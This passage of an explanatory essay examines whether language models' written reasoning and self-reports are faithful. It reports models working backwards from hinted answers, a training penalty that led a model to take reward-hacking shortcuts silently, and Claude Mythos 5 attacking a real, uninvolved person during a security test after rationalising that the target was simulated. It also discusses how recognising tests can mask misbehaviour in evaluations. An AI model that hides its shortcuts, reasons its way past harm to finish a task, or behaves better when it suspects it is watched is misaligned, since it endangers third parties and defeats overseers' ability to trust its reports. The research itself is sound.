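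That account came after the answer, so it could not have contributed to it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, which is why people hope it is more trustworthy. The standard test is to compare the model's answers with and without a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If the answer changes, the cue affected it, and a chain of thought that argues for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion is unfaithful, however convincing it is. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that written reasoning could be unfaithful in this way, though the models they tested are now far out of date.

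Anthropic's researchers examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal computation. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model represented the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its written reasoning implied. For a problem that required the cosine of a large number, its answer described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one inside the model. When the prompt included a suggested final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer to a value for the cosine, then presented the steps as if it had worked forwards.

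Changing the prompt also gave evidence of this. When the researchers suggested a different answer to the cosine problem, the model wrote different steps that led to that answer. On the square-root problem, it kept getting the right answer whatever they suggested. Changing the prompt was therefore enough to show that the model's reasoning on the cosine problem depended on the hint, and studying its internals showed how it used the hint.

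More recent evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues cite two papers by Harry Mayne and colleagues. The first, from 2025, found that models are unreliable when they describe what change to the input would alter their answer. The second, from 2026, made a "positive case for faithfulness" because models' explanations help people or other models predict the behaviour of the model giving them. Both can be right, since an explanation that mentions the income on a loan application may help someone predict the model's next decision even if the model is wrong about how much more income would have changed this one.

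Training might improve self-explanations. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to train two models, Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B, to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. They then tested the models on a kind of question that was not in the training. Each prompt contained a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model had to say whether its answer would change without it. Both models did much better than before training.

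Earlier methods had not transferred as well. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts found that a training method that added 35 points on planted cues added only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A test with one known cue can therefore make a method look more useful than it is.

However, the trained models may not have been introspecting. On new CHIVE cases, they predicted their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. If either model had information about itself that no outsider could get, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other, equally informed model could, but neither did. Earlier studies of this question had conflicting results, and an experiment on two small models cannot settle it.

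Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The larger Qwen model attributed its answers to the cue more accurately, improving from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller one did not improve. The explanations helped weak models predict what Qwen would do on other cases, but misled strong ones because their confident, specific claims were often false. Such claims are worse than vague ones because a reader can't easily tell which are true.

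### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also make a chain of thought less faithful by accident. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included an analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, had affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report, were these:

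| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The last two rows allow a rough estimate of how the number of shortcuts changed, if the features of the solutions are a fair guide to that number. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Open shortcuts fell by only a tenth while silent ones roughly quadrupled, yet someone who monitored only the words would have thought that the problem was going away.

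In a comparable run scored without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But this was one small run with one comparison, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model.

The training run changes what a reader can infer from a chain of thought. If the model says it is taking a shortcut, that is still good evidence that it is, because nothing in such training encourages false confessions. But a chain of thought with no such admission is much weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut if the developers have ever rewarded it for leaving admissions out. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether this happened, so even this simple use of self-explanations requires some knowledge of how the model was trained.

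### What changed the model's answer and what changed its behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a practical reason to compare these methods. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. If that false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it.

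Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. When a task is too long for one prompt, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The team made edited versions of the summary from just before the attack, adding evidence that the person was real and uninvolved. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary, and separately asked it about the person and the limits of the test.

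With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of its task. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the team kept those 16 edits and added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The edits therefore give a fairly clear input explanation. Evidence about the person changed what the model said when asked but had no visible effect on what it did, while a direct prohibition changed its behaviour most of the time. This contradicts the simple explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked evidence that the person was real. The effect of the prohibition is less certain than it looks, because the team tested it only together with the other 16 edits, and with 25 runs the true rate of continued attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.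 The prohibition was also in the model's own notes, and a model might follow it more reliably if it came from the developer or the user, as it would in ordinary use.

Mythos 5 was not the only model whose answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its behaviour. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the person was real, it found a clear gap in three of the models. So self-reports can be sensitive to the prompt, just as other outputs can.

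Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at the reasons models gave for thinking the person was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. In one, the model inferred that the person was an AI because their project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers have such files. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

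They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favours whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. The one-sided errors are good evidence for a bias, but its cause is harder to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, and that the model's training in good behaviour carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They call their evidence for this indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

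### When a model suspects a test

All these experiments assume that the model behaves in the replay as it would in the original situation. Holtzman and Tan once wrote that models do not suffer from observer effects, but a model can often tell from its prompt that somebody is testing it. Let *T* mean that the model takes the situation for a test. The rate of a behaviour *B* is then a mixture:

p(B | x) = p(T | x) × p(B | x, T) + p(not T | x) × p(B | x, not T)

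Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80% of researchers' evaluations as tests, they will measure a misbehavior rate of 2%. If the next version has the same tendencies but classifies 95% of the evaluations as tests, they will measure 0.5%. The new model will seem four times as safe, although it would misbehave just as often in situations it classified as real.

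Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an unauthorised attack in 60% of runs. Later Anthropic models did so far less often. Mythos 5.1, for example, attempted it in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 considered whether its alignment (whether it would behave as its developers intend) was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. The team could not determine how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

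Suspicion can also push the results the other way. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so a simulation could exaggerate how badly it would behave in reality. GPT-6 Astra attempted the last stage in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The institute therefore left this model out of the replays. The institute still counts such attacks as evidence of a problem, because they broke the rules of the task even in a simulation and because Mythos 5 had been just as ready to call a real person simulated.

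No edit to the prompt changes only a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A sentence stating that the situation is real may itself look like part of a test. Adding realistic detail makes the scenario more convincing, but it also changes the facts the model has to act on. With the animation script, researchers could rename two parameters and leave the arithmetic alone, but no separate piece of text contains the model's suspicion.

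If the model writes its suspicion down, researchers can compare the responses that mention it with those that don't. This shows only a correlation, because whatever prompted the suspicion may also have affected the behaviour. If the model writes nothing, they can't sort the responses, and asking afterwards doesn't solve this. When the team asked Mythos 5 about the scenarios' purpose, it identified them as tests of alignment 45% of the time, compared with 2% unprompted. It may have had suspicions it didn't write down, or it may have got the idea from the question.

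Interpretability researchers are most interested in cases like these, because neither the prompt nor the output reveals the belief. According to Karvonen and colleagues, developers have already used internal tools to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. But nobody has an independent way to check the result. Three such tools failed on questions with known answers, which Karvonen and colleagues regard as a bad sign for questions whose answers are unknown.

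Changing the activations is more promising than reading them. If researchers found a direction that represents the belief that someone is testing the model, they could suppress it, keep the prompt the same and see whether the behaviour changed. They would first have to show that the direction does not also represent related things, such as caution or the presence of an authority. Otherwise, as with a clumsy change to the prompt, they could be changing several things at once and would not know which one affected the behaviour.
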